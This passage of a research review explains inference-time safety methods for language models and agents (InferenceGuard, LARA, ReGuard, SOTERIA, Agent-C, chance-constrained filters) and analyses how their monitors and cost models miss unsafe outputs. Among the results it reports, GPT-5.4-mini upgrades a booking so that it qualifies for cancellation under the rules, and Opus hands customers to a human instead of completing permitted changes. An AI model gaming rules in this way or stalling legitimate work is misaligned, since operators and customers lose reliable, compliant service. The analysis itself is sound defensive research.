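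Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test examples, many of them requests for help with something harmful. They used two language models, Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The safety budget was 10 per response. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in a journal as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, but the figures here come from the 2025 version.

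The baselines were existing methods, adapted for safety with either a multiplier of 5 or the budget tracker. Best-of-N generates N complete responses and picks the best. Beam search extends the most promising candidates block by block, as InferenceGuard does, but without the second attempt. ARGS chooses one token at a time. For best-of-N and beam search, the table shows the runs with the most candidates, which were 500 and 256 respectively for Alpaca, and 200 and 128 for Beaver.

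| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: within budget | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N, multiplier | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best-of-N, tracker | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 52.4% | 6.69 | 60 | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beam search, tracker | 61.8% | 8.69 | 82 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
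| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard kept the most responses within the budget for both models. For Beaver, its reward was almost as high as the best baseline's. For Alpaca, beam search with the tracker had a higher reward, but more than a third of its responses exceeded the budget.

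The tracker improved both safety and reward whenever it replaced the multiplier in the same search. These improvements do not seem to be due to a poorly chosen multiplier, since doubling it to 10 raised the share of Alpaca's best-of-500 responses within the budget only from 52.2% to 54.0%.

A high safety rate does not show that a method gives useful answers, since a program that refused every request might achieve one too. ARGS guided only by the cost model kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within the budget, but its reward was close to zero and its answers were often unfinished or ungrammatical.

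InferenceGuard was also slow. With the critic, Alpaca took 71 seconds to generate a response of at most 128 tokens, about 65 times as long as without guidance, and Beaver took 39 seconds.

### From the theorem to 91%

According to the theorem, responses stay within the safety budget with probability 1, but about 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded it. One reason is that the search samples only a finite number of continuations. If 1% of a model's continuations are safe, a batch of 128 will contain no safe ones 28% of the time.

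For Alpaca, safe responses were often rarer than that. Best-of-500 with the tracker picks a response within the budget whenever there is one, so for 34% of the prompts, all 500 of Alpaca's responses must have exceeded the budget. Sampling more from the same distribution is an inefficient way to handle such prompts, which probably explains why InferenceGuard's second attempt helps so much. Beam search with the tracker and 128 candidates kept 58.9% of Alpaca's responses within the budget, compared with 88.1% for InferenceGuard without the critic, which differs mainly in making a second attempt with blocked tokens.

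Blocking tokens can also damage the writing. One test prompt asked how to attack a bank's computers and cause economic panic. Without guidance, Alpaca began to explain how. With InferenceGuard and the critic, it refused, but in clumsy English, warning that "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

If the second batch also fails, the program continues with the unsafe candidates. They all have the same score, so the scoring doesn't favour the least harmful one. The predictive safety filter handles the equivalent case better, by looking for the smallest violation. InferenceGuard could also check the remaining budget at the end and replace any response that exceeds it with a fixed refusal. As long as the refusal itself fits the budget, no response would then exceed it, though some users would get a less helpful answer.

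The critic can also introduce errors by accepting an opening that doesn't lead to a safe response or rejecting a good one. Adding it still helped on balance, raising the share of Alpaca's responses within the budget by 2.9 percentage points while slightly lowering the reward.

Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to score the results. The 91% and 100% figures therefore show how often the search satisfied the cost model, and they do not account for the model's mistakes. People might judge the responses differently.

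A larger search finds more safe responses, but also more harmful ones that the cost model wrongly passes. Suppose all 128 candidates are harmful and the cost model passes 1% of harmful texts. If its errors are independent, at least one candidate gets through 72% of the time, and the program then chooses a harmful response because only the wrongly passed candidates appear safe.

The reported costs also conflict with the theorem's first premise. Most methods in the comparison had a negative average cost, so the cost model must give some texts negative scores. If the tracker uses those scores directly, harmless sentences can offset a harmful one. For example, a passage scored −5 followed by one scored 14 totals 9, which is within the budget. Setting negative scores to zero would restore the premise, but the budget would then need a new value.

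The averages are hard to interpret. Unguided Alpaca had an average cost of 1.33, but 70% of its responses had a cost above 10. If both figures use the same scale, the other responses must average below about −19. The average may instead describe a score for the finished response, with the budget applying to a running total.

Alpaca dates from 2023 and Beaver is a safety-trained version of it, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would exceed such a budget. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

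### One price for all responses: LARA

Ji and colleagues rejected multipliers partly because somebody has to tune them. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) avoid tuning with a method called LARA, which calculates a single multiplier, λ, for a given language model and budget. Any search method can then rank responses by r − λc, where r is the reward and c measures how unsafe the whole response is.

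LARA starts from a limit on expected cost. It looks for the distribution of responses that has the highest average reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, while keeping the average cost at or below a budget τ. The solution multiplies the original probability of each response by

exp((r − λc)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The only unknown is λ. Raising it never increases the average cost, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

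Suppose a model is equally likely to give a harmful reply with reward 2 and cost 4 or a harmless one with reward 1 and cost 0, and β is 1. With λ = 0, the harmful reply has a probability of 73% and the average cost is 2.9. Meeting a budget of 1 requires raising λ to about 0.52, which lowers the harmful reply's probability to 25%. The average cost is then 1, but one reply in four still has a cost of 4.

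Because the average also covers all prompts, a chatbot that mostly answers harmless questions can meet the limit while giving harmful answers to the few dangerous ones. Chittepu and colleagues describe the result as a soft constraint and acknowledge that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

They calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. This value may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. To allow for this, they recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range. They call this a practical heuristic and do not analyse how much protection it gives.

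Chittepu and colleagues claim exactness only for the expected-cost limit with methods that sample whole responses, such as best-of-N. For methods that choose one token at a time, they call λ a heuristic, because each token's exact probability depends on every possible continuation.

Even best-of-N matches the theory only approximately, because it always picks the highest-scoring response, whereas the theory requires sampling responses in the calculated proportions. In the two-reply example, the harmless reply scores higher, so best-of-20 would choose the harmful one only if all 20 samples were harmful, which happens about once in a million. The average cost would be almost 0 instead of 1. This is safer than the budget requires, but it gives up reward that the budget allowed.

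In practice, the average cost came close to the budget. The table shows results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The cost model gives negative scores to harmless text, so a lower budget is stricter.

| Budget for average cost | Price λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
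| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | – |

The penalty needed to meet the budget rises steeply near the limit of what the model can do. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 made the required penalty ten times larger, and no penalty was large enough to reach −5. Chittepu and colleagues used a budget of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for another small model, Qwen-2.5-3B. They chose these values to suit the costs each model already had, so meeting the budget does not show that a response is acceptably safe.

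### Do other judges agree?

Chittepu and colleagues then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they did not score the responses with the same reward and cost models that guided the search, but used different ones.

On these scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty weight of 0.6 gave Llama the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that left the language model unchanged. Without a penalty on harm, the responses were very harmful. A penalty weight of 2 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the language model on human preferences, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model under a limit on expected harm, did better than both.

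Methods that choose one token at a time were safer than the basic model but less helpful. The best of them, CD-Q, uses a network that predicts the future reward of an unfinished text, much as InferenceGuard's critic does. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the poor results of ARGS partly to its use of a reward model trained on complete responses to score unfinished text.

They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the same responses from 1 to 10. Its ratings of the best-of-20 responses hardly changed whether the penalty weight was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so its ratings wouldn't show a gain in one that came with a loss in the other.

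That may be right, but the scoring models come from the same research group as the BeaverTails data, which Chittepu and colleagues used to train the models that guided the search. The two sets of models may make the same mistakes, and part of the improvement would then appear only in the scores. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations, but neither study reports any.

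## Recovery instead of refusal for language-model agents: ReGuard

A chatbot that cannot find a harmless answer can usually refuse safely, but a language model acting as an agent, for example by steering a vehicle or operating a website, may not be able to. If it is driving towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next command, the car keeps moving and crashes. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that an agent's safety depends on the consequences of a whole sequence of actions.

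The ReGuard paper argues that most guardrails for language models have two weaknesses. They judge an action by its text or its immediate effect, so they can pass a series of acceptable-looking steps that ends in harm. When they find a problem, they only block the action, which leaves the agent in whatever danger it was in. ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail", is a safety filter that replaces a dangerous action with one that leads away from the danger. It reads a text description of the situation and does not need the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

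### The best achievable worst margin

The designer first defines a failure margin ℓ(s), the signed distance between a state s and failure. This can be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a car, or the budget minus the cost of the basket for a shopping agent. A negative margin means the failure has happened.

The safety value V(s) is the best achievable worst margin from state s:

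V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(sₜ)).

Suppose a car can go straight, with margins of 6, 3 and −1 m over the next three steps, or turn, with margins of 1, 1 and 3 m. The worst margin is −1 m if it goes straight and 1 m if it turns, so the safety value is 1 m and the car should turn. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. With these margins as rewards, the total would be 8 for going straight and 5 for turning, so the car would go straight and crash.

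If V(s) is negative, every policy leads to failure. The states where it is zero or more make up the safe set. A Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one, makes it possible to compute V one step at a time:

V(s) = max over actions a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(s′)}.

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and Q(s, a) is the worst margin if the agent takes action a and then does everything it can to stay safe. Both parts of the filter use Q. The monitor allows the agent's proposed action if its Q is above zero. Otherwise the fallback takes the action with the highest Q.

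Suppose a shopping basket holds five items at $20 and five at $9. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before the shop charges the user. If the margin counts only at checkout, the best plan is to remove all five $20 items, which leaves $45 and a margin of $5. If the agent removes a $9 item first, it can then remove only four of the $20 items, which leaves $56. Q is therefore −6 for removing a $9 item and 5 for removing a $20 item, so if the agent proposes to remove a $9 item first, the filter has it remove a $20 item instead.

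A guardrail that checked only one step ahead would treat these clicks the same, because either one leaves the basket far over budget. If it blocked every click that left the basket over budget, the user would pay the full $145.

When an action has several possible outcomes, Pandya and colleagues use the expected value of the next state, which can hide a rare disaster just as a limit on average cost can. This problem did not arise in their driving test, where each steering command had only one outcome.

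### Turning a language model into a safety function

SanDRA computes reachable sets from a model of how vehicles move. ReGuard learns Q by trial and error in a simulator. The Bellman equation above is unsuitable as a direct learning target because, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, it is not a contraction, so repeated updates need not settle on one answer. Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 with a discounted version:

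Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

The discount factor γ acts like the probability that the run continues after each step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value. ReGuard sets γ to 0.99.

Discounting can make the monitor miss a distant failure. Suppose a car will stay 5 m from any obstacle for n steps and then crash with a margin of −1, whatever it does. Its discounted value is 5 − 6 × 0.99ⁿ, which is positive once n reaches 19, so the monitor would classify the car as safe.

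In the driving test the function also includes a target, so a positive value means the car can reach the goal without crashing. Discounting then makes this value conservative, because a run that ends early counts as missing the goal. With the target included, ReGuard's fallback learns both to do the task and to avoid crashes, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter leaves the task entirely to the controller.

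Pandya and colleagues retrained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, so that its scores for the possible next tokens became values of Q. An action can take several tokens, but the world changes only when the action is complete, so the margin stays the same until then.

Training a language model purely for safety can make it produce gibberish. Developers usually prevent this by penalising differences from the original model, but the penalty would shift the scores, so zero would no longer separate safe from unsafe. ReGuard instead chooses only among tokens to which the original model assigns high probability.

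### Steering without brakes

In the main test, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s along a track 60 m wide with two round obstacles. Every half second, the system reads a description of the car's surroundings and answers a multiple-choice question about whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car cannot brake, and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. If it is heading straight for the edge from less than 12 m away, it will leave the track however it steers.

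Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could use the simulator's exact state to compute a nearly ideal filter for comparison. They say they are not proposing language models as drivers. In the table, each system made every steering decision itself, so the results measure ReGuard's fallback, not its monitor.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
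| Trained to copy the full-access version | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the full-access version with only text as input. The full-access version still failed in 13.2% of runs, probably because some runs began in states where no steering could have kept the car safe. If so, ReGuard's avoidable failure rate is closer to 6% than to 19%.

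The source of the training signal made a large difference. ReGuard learned from what happened to the simulated car. When the training signal came instead from a language model's judgement of whether each action would keep the car safe, the success rate fell to 44.4%. A model trained on the full-access version's answers did slightly better than ReGuard, but such answers are rarely available.

The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with almost no time to reason. Their results show that a small specialised model could beat much larger general ones at the time, but they are weak evidence of how well current models would drive.

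ReGuard's monitor did less well than its fallback. It accepted 99% of the actions from which the fallback could still keep the car safe, but flagged only 56% of the unsafe ones. It let the other 44% through because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. Discounting cannot explain this because it lowers the values in this test, so errors in what the network learned are the more likely cause. A stricter threshold than zero would probably catch more unsafe actions but also cause more interventions.

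GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It correctly classified 92% of unsafe actions but only 2% of safe ones, so a filter that relied on it would override almost everything the agent did.

### When stopping counts as safe

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around three Llama models of different sizes and compared it with LlamaGuard, a guardrail that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Since LlamaGuard was not designed for driving, they trained an equivalent on 200,000 examples from the simulator, each labelled by whether the next step would end in failure.

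ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although its training used only the smallest. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action. This prevented the agent from failing but also from reaching the goal, and LlamaGuard's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models.

Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard did not help much, even with the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own, because LlamaGuard triggered it too late. The car covers 5 m per step, so a monitor that looks one step ahead flags driving straight at the edge only in the last 5 m, but turning away takes 12 m. ReGuard trains its monitor and fallback together, so the monitor can intervene early enough for the fallback to work.

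This comparison makes refusal look worse than it would in many real situations. A real car can brake, and SanDRA's fail-safe plan often does. Similarly, a shopping agent that stops before checkout normally buys nothing. Refusal is dangerous when the situation keeps changing after the agent stops acting, and guardrail designers have to work out whether that applies to their system.

### Shopping baskets and stubborn drivers

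The shopping test puts the agent under time pressure. The agent sees a web page with up to ten items in a basket and can remove at most five before checkout. It succeeds if the final total is within a $50 budget.

ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting baskets (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five (50% to 62.5%). With so few baskets, the difference of two between ReGuard and the best Llama models could easily be due to chance. The task also has a simple solution, removing the five most expensive items, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without 150 hours of training.

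In a third test, ReGuard advised a driver, played by another language model (Llama-3.1-8B), instead of steering the car. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise deliberately chose a different action. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering choice, which the full-access version had computed, so its task was to word the advice so that the driver would follow it.

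The baseline for advice at every step is an untrained Llama-3.2-1B adviser, and the baseline for advice given only when the monitor detected danger is the driver alone.

| Advice | Driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Ordinary | 82.4% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Every step | Needs urgency | 42.9% | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| Only in danger | Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
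| Only in danger | Needs urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

ReGuard helped in every case, but the ordinary driver did better when an untrained adviser gave advice at every step (82.4%) than when ReGuard gave advice only in danger (64.2%). Both advisers had the correct answer in their prompts, so much of the benefit came from the driver receiving that answer often. The monitor still intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other driver.

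For these longer messages, ReGuard adds its safety scores to the original model's scores to keep the language coherent. With the driver who needed urgency, it learned to stress the danger and write its recommended action in capitals. That worked on a simulated driver with fixed instructions, but a person might start to ignore the messages if they always sounded urgent.

### What "reliably" rests on

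The evidence suggests that learning from outcomes produced a much better guardrail than learning from a language model's judgements. Pandya and colleagues go further, writing that guardrails of this kind can "reliably steer LLM agents clear of catastrophic outcomes". A failure rate of 18.8% in a simple simulation with two fixed obstacles does not support that claim, even if two thirds of those failures were unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues also state that ReGuard has no formal guarantee, though statistical tests on the finished guardrail could add one.

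The method also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, because an agent cannot learn about crashes or bankruptcies by causing them in the real world. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building such simulators is an open problem for many kinds of agent. A car on an empty track or a basket with prices is fairly easy to simulate, but an agent that manages someone's email could cause harm through other people's reactions, which are much harder to simulate. Each guardrail also enforces one fixed definition of failure, so a new limit may require new training.

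An alternative to the simulator is to have a language model predict what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and its analysis of failures found that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the safety policy it receives. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving these predictions more influence does not steadily improve safety, can reduce task completion, and makes the system much more expensive to run.

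### Explicit rules on tool calls

Many agents act only through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as "cancel reservation RES123". A program can check these calls against written rules without simulating anything. For example, an airline might require the agent, before cancelling a booking, to confirm that the customer has not yet flown. The formal rule would be that the agent can cancel a reservation only after a check of that reservation has returned "true".

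Blocking calls that break such rules can leave the agent stuck, much as it did in the driving test. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled airline and retail requests. The agents were built on two small open models, and a language model checked their tool calls. The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that blocking unsafe actions one by one does not ensure that the task ends safely.

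He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address this by preparing a plan before the agent acts:

1. A language model writes a plan as a small program, with branches for what the tools might return.
2. An automated verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules, gives each tool valid inputs and cannot get stuck. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.
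3. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide. Before each tool call, a monitor adds the call to the record of earlier ones and blocks it if the result would break a rule.
4. After a block, the plan shows the agent which steps are still available.

The verifier can also enforce required actions, which a monitor that only blocks calls cannot do. For example, if the agent must read a file back after writing it, the verifier can reject any plan that leaves out the read.

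The table shows the share of tasks completed with two of the four models tested. It covers 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer office and file-handling tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The last three columns count only tasks completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Model | No guardrail, all completed | No guardrail, no violation | Best other guardrail | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
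| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

With SOTERIA, no model broke any rules. On the retail tasks, the other guardrails did worse than no guardrail at all, while SOTERIA nearly doubled Opus's success rate. Without the plan, which specified when to act, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

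The Toolathlon results show a trade-off between safety and usefulness, although He and colleagues conclude that the two "need not be traded off". Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with SOTERIA. SOTERIA also raised the cost of each airline task with Opus from $0.32 to about $0.80. In five repeats of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%. That difference could be due to chance.

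The agent did not always follow the verified plans, so the monitor was still needed. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke at least one rule in 20% of airline tasks.

Another way to recover from a block is to rewrite the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a call while the model is writing it and makes the model generate another if the call would break a rule. With open models, Agent-C can go back and change part of a call, much as AdapTrack does with code. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks without a violation, up from 76.5%. In tests where a user tried to make it break the rules, the share of harmful outcomes fell from 29.4% to zero.

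Agent-C comes with a proof that every tool call it allows keeps the record consistent with the rules. If it finds no compliant call within its retry limit, it issues an error message that changes nothing. This refusal is safe only if no harm occurs while the agent waits.

These guarantees are stronger than anything ReGuard offers, but they cover the written rules, not the outcome. SOTERIA's perfect score is measured against the same rules that its monitor enforces, and He and colleagues corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. In one airline task without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer to business class so that the booking would qualify for cancellation. SOTERIA's eligibility rule allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, so that rule alone would not have stopped this.

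## A stated probability of safety: chance constraints on any model's output

SOTERIA's monitor can check a tool call exactly, because the rule and the record of earlier calls are both available to it. No program can check in that way whether an answer is harmless, or whether customers will want a product an hour from now. A designer can still limit how often the system gets such things wrong. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, which means limiting the probability of a violation:

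Pr(c(u, s) < 0) ≤ r.

Here u is the output, s is whatever the system cannot observe directly, c is negative when the output is unsafe, and r is the violation rate the designer will accept, such as 1%. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published the idea in 1959 as chance-constrained programming, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning language models.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, apply a chance constraint to the output of any AI model, whether it steers a robot, plans production or writes text. A second network labels each proposed output as safe or unsafe, and test data are used to estimate how reliable those labels are. The system then solves an optimisation problem to choose the best output whose estimated risk is low enough.

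### From a label to a probability

The second network, the safety classifier, is usually a smaller version of the main model. It makes mistakes, so an output it labels "safe" may be unsafe. Kim and colleagues measure these mistakes with internal test data, which are examples whose true labels are known.

Suppose the internal test data for a chatbot contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless replies, and the classifier accepts 20 of the harmful ones and 900 of the harmless ones. The designer also has to supply a prior, the share of all the chatbot's replies that are harmful. If it is 10%, then 10,000 replies include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier accepts 20, and 9,000 harmless ones, of which it accepts 8,100. The risk that an accepted reply is harmful is 20/8,120, or about 0.25%. This is Bayes' rule:

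Pr(harmful | accepted) = Pr(accepted | harmful) × Pr(harmful) / Pr(accepted).

With a limit of 1%, the chatbot may send any reply the classifier accepts. But if half of all replies were harmful, the same classifier would leave a risk of 2.2%, which exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior, which the internal test data do not provide.

### Choosing the output

The optimiser chooses the output with the lowest task cost from those that meet the limit. In the robot test, the program divides the model's range of possible movements into candidates, removes the unsafe ones and samples from the rest. In the chatbot test, the model writes 16 candidate replies. If no candidate passes, the robot slows down or stops, and the chatbot apologises and declines to answer.

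A classifier with two labels gives only two risk figures, one for accepted outputs and one for rejected ones. In the example, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% changes nothing, while tightening it to 0.2% rules out every reply. Kim and colleagues solve this by adding a constant to the classifier's scores, making the classifier stricter or more lenient, until the estimated risk of an accepted output matches the limit. This requires no retraining, though they warn that performance may drop when the new limit is far from the one used in training.

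### Testing on data the classifier has seen

The internal test data also help to train the classifier, so it could get better at these examples without getting better at new ones. The measured error rate would then be too low. Kim and colleagues correct for this with what they call conservative testing. They count how many examples would get each label if the classifier's scores moved by up to ξ in any direction, then use the least favourable counts.

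Suppose 30 of the 1,000 harmful replies are accepted or are close enough to the boundary to be accepted after such a change. Suppose also that 12 of those 30, and 880 of the harmless replies, would be accepted whatever the change. The estimated risk for 10,000 replies then rises from 20/8,120, or 0.25%, to 30/(12 + 7,920), or 0.38%.

The theorem gives two conditions under which the true acceptance rates lie between the lower and upper counts:

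- Take any subset of the examples with the same true label, say 30 out of 100. Inputs within a distance ζ of those 30 must make up at least 30% of the inputs with that label that the system will meet.
- For any two inputs closer together than ζ, the classifier's scores differ by at most ξ.

If the classifier accepts an example by a margin of more than ξ, it also accepts every input within ζ of that example. By the first condition, inputs within ζ of at least one such example make up at least as large a share of real inputs as these examples do of the test data. The true acceptance rate therefore can't be below the lower count. The same argument applied to rejected examples shows that it can't be above the upper count. Because the first condition covers every subset, both bounds hold whichever examples the training favoured.

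If the prior is also correct and some output is feasible, the chosen output meets the chance constraint. But Kim and colleagues treat ξ as a tunable setting, including in their own experiments, and concede that its value may be smaller than the proof requires. For the tested systems, the measured violation rates are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

They also prove what they call the first scaling law in AI safety. To keep both kinds of classifier error below α, the expected number of internal test examples is at most

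A·α^(−2n),

where n is the number of measurements in each input and A is a constant. Halving the error may take 16 times as much data with two measurements, and about a million times as much with ten. This is an upper limit, and the experiments did improve as the data grew, but it promises little for a camera image or a long prompt.

Keeping the test data out of training avoids the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) splits its data in two, trains a candidate model on one part and runs a safety test on the other. If there is too little data to be confident, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model. Splitting the data leaves less for training, but the test doesn't require a condition like the one on ζ.

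### Three experiments

| Experiment | What counts as unsafe | Baselines | Claimed gain in safety at similar performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | Making a product when demand is too low | A statistical rule and two neural-network methods | Up to 28 times |
| Simulated robot | An action that leads into a hazard within 60 steps | Three reinforcement-learning methods | Up to 140 times |
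| Text generation | A reply that a learned cost model scores as harmful | A safety-trained language model and simpler filters | Up to 3 times |

In the production test, the planner set quantities for four products each hour, based on the previous 24 hours of demand. The demand figures were records of electricity use and weather in New York, on a scale from 0 to 10. Making a product when demand was below 3 counted as a violation. The limits on materials were known exactly, so the optimiser enforced them as hard constraints. Kim and colleagues ran the test 100 times with different prices and limits, and report higher revenue than three baselines. The first used the mean and spread of recent demand, the second predicted demand and then optimised, and the third used a network to choose the quantities directly.

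Each year supplied only 8,760 hours of data. With a reasonable ξ, this was too little for conservative testing to make up for reusing test data, so the researchers used a separate year of internal test data when they evaluated the finished system.

The robot test had far more data, with 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe examples from simulation. An agent in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, had to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The baselines were PPO, a standard learning method that ignored safety; PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier for collisions; and PPO-Barrier, which learns a barrier function. At its strictest settings, the new framework, built on PPO-Lag, had 3 collisions in 10,000 runs of 1,000 actions each. Ordinary PPO-Lag had between 1,000 and 3,000 at the same reward, a larger difference than the factor of 140 claimed in the abstract.

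The limit r applies to actions, not collisions. One collision can make up to 60 earlier actions unsafe, so three collisions could mean 180 unsafe actions, or 18 per million. The strictest limit in the test was 10 per million, so the collision record, though excellent, doesn't clearly show that the system met it.

In the text experiment, the main model was OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022 that had been given safety training, and the classifier was OPT-350M, about a quarter of its size. The framework gave safer replies than the main model alone at similar helpfulness, kept violations below the chosen limits, and required 18% more computation. Kim and colleagues also tried ordinary filters, which lacked the framework's conservative testing and special training method. The framework beat one of these filters but only matched another, so much of the benefit in this test may have come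 from filtering alone. As with InferenceGuard, a learned cost model supplied the labels, so the violation rates don't account for that model's mistakes.

### How much a clean record proves

If trials are independent and each has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A system with a violation rate of 1% or more would therefore complete 300 trials without a violation at most 4.9% of the time, so seeing no violations in 300 trials supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1%.

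For other values of n, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is approximately ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

| Independent trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. One violation in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The same rule gives the 3% bound for DiRecT's 100 robot-arm runs.

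The trials also have to be independent. The 10 million actions in the robot test were not, because each depended on the one before, so it is safer to count runs. Three collisions in 10,000 runs support an upper bound of about 8 per 10,000 runs. In a real system, a run of 1,000 actions might last only a few minutes.

### Conformal prediction

Kim and colleagues adjust their classifier to match a limit by choosing a cut-off from labelled data. Conformal prediction is a widely used way to choose such a cut-off without a prior or any assumption about how smooth the network is.

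Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and its designer wants a circle around the prediction that contains the pedestrian at least 90% of the time. The designer knows the errors of 19 earlier predictions, and the two largest were 60 cm and 42 cm. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 errors. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is at most 42 cm, so a radius of 42 cm is enough.

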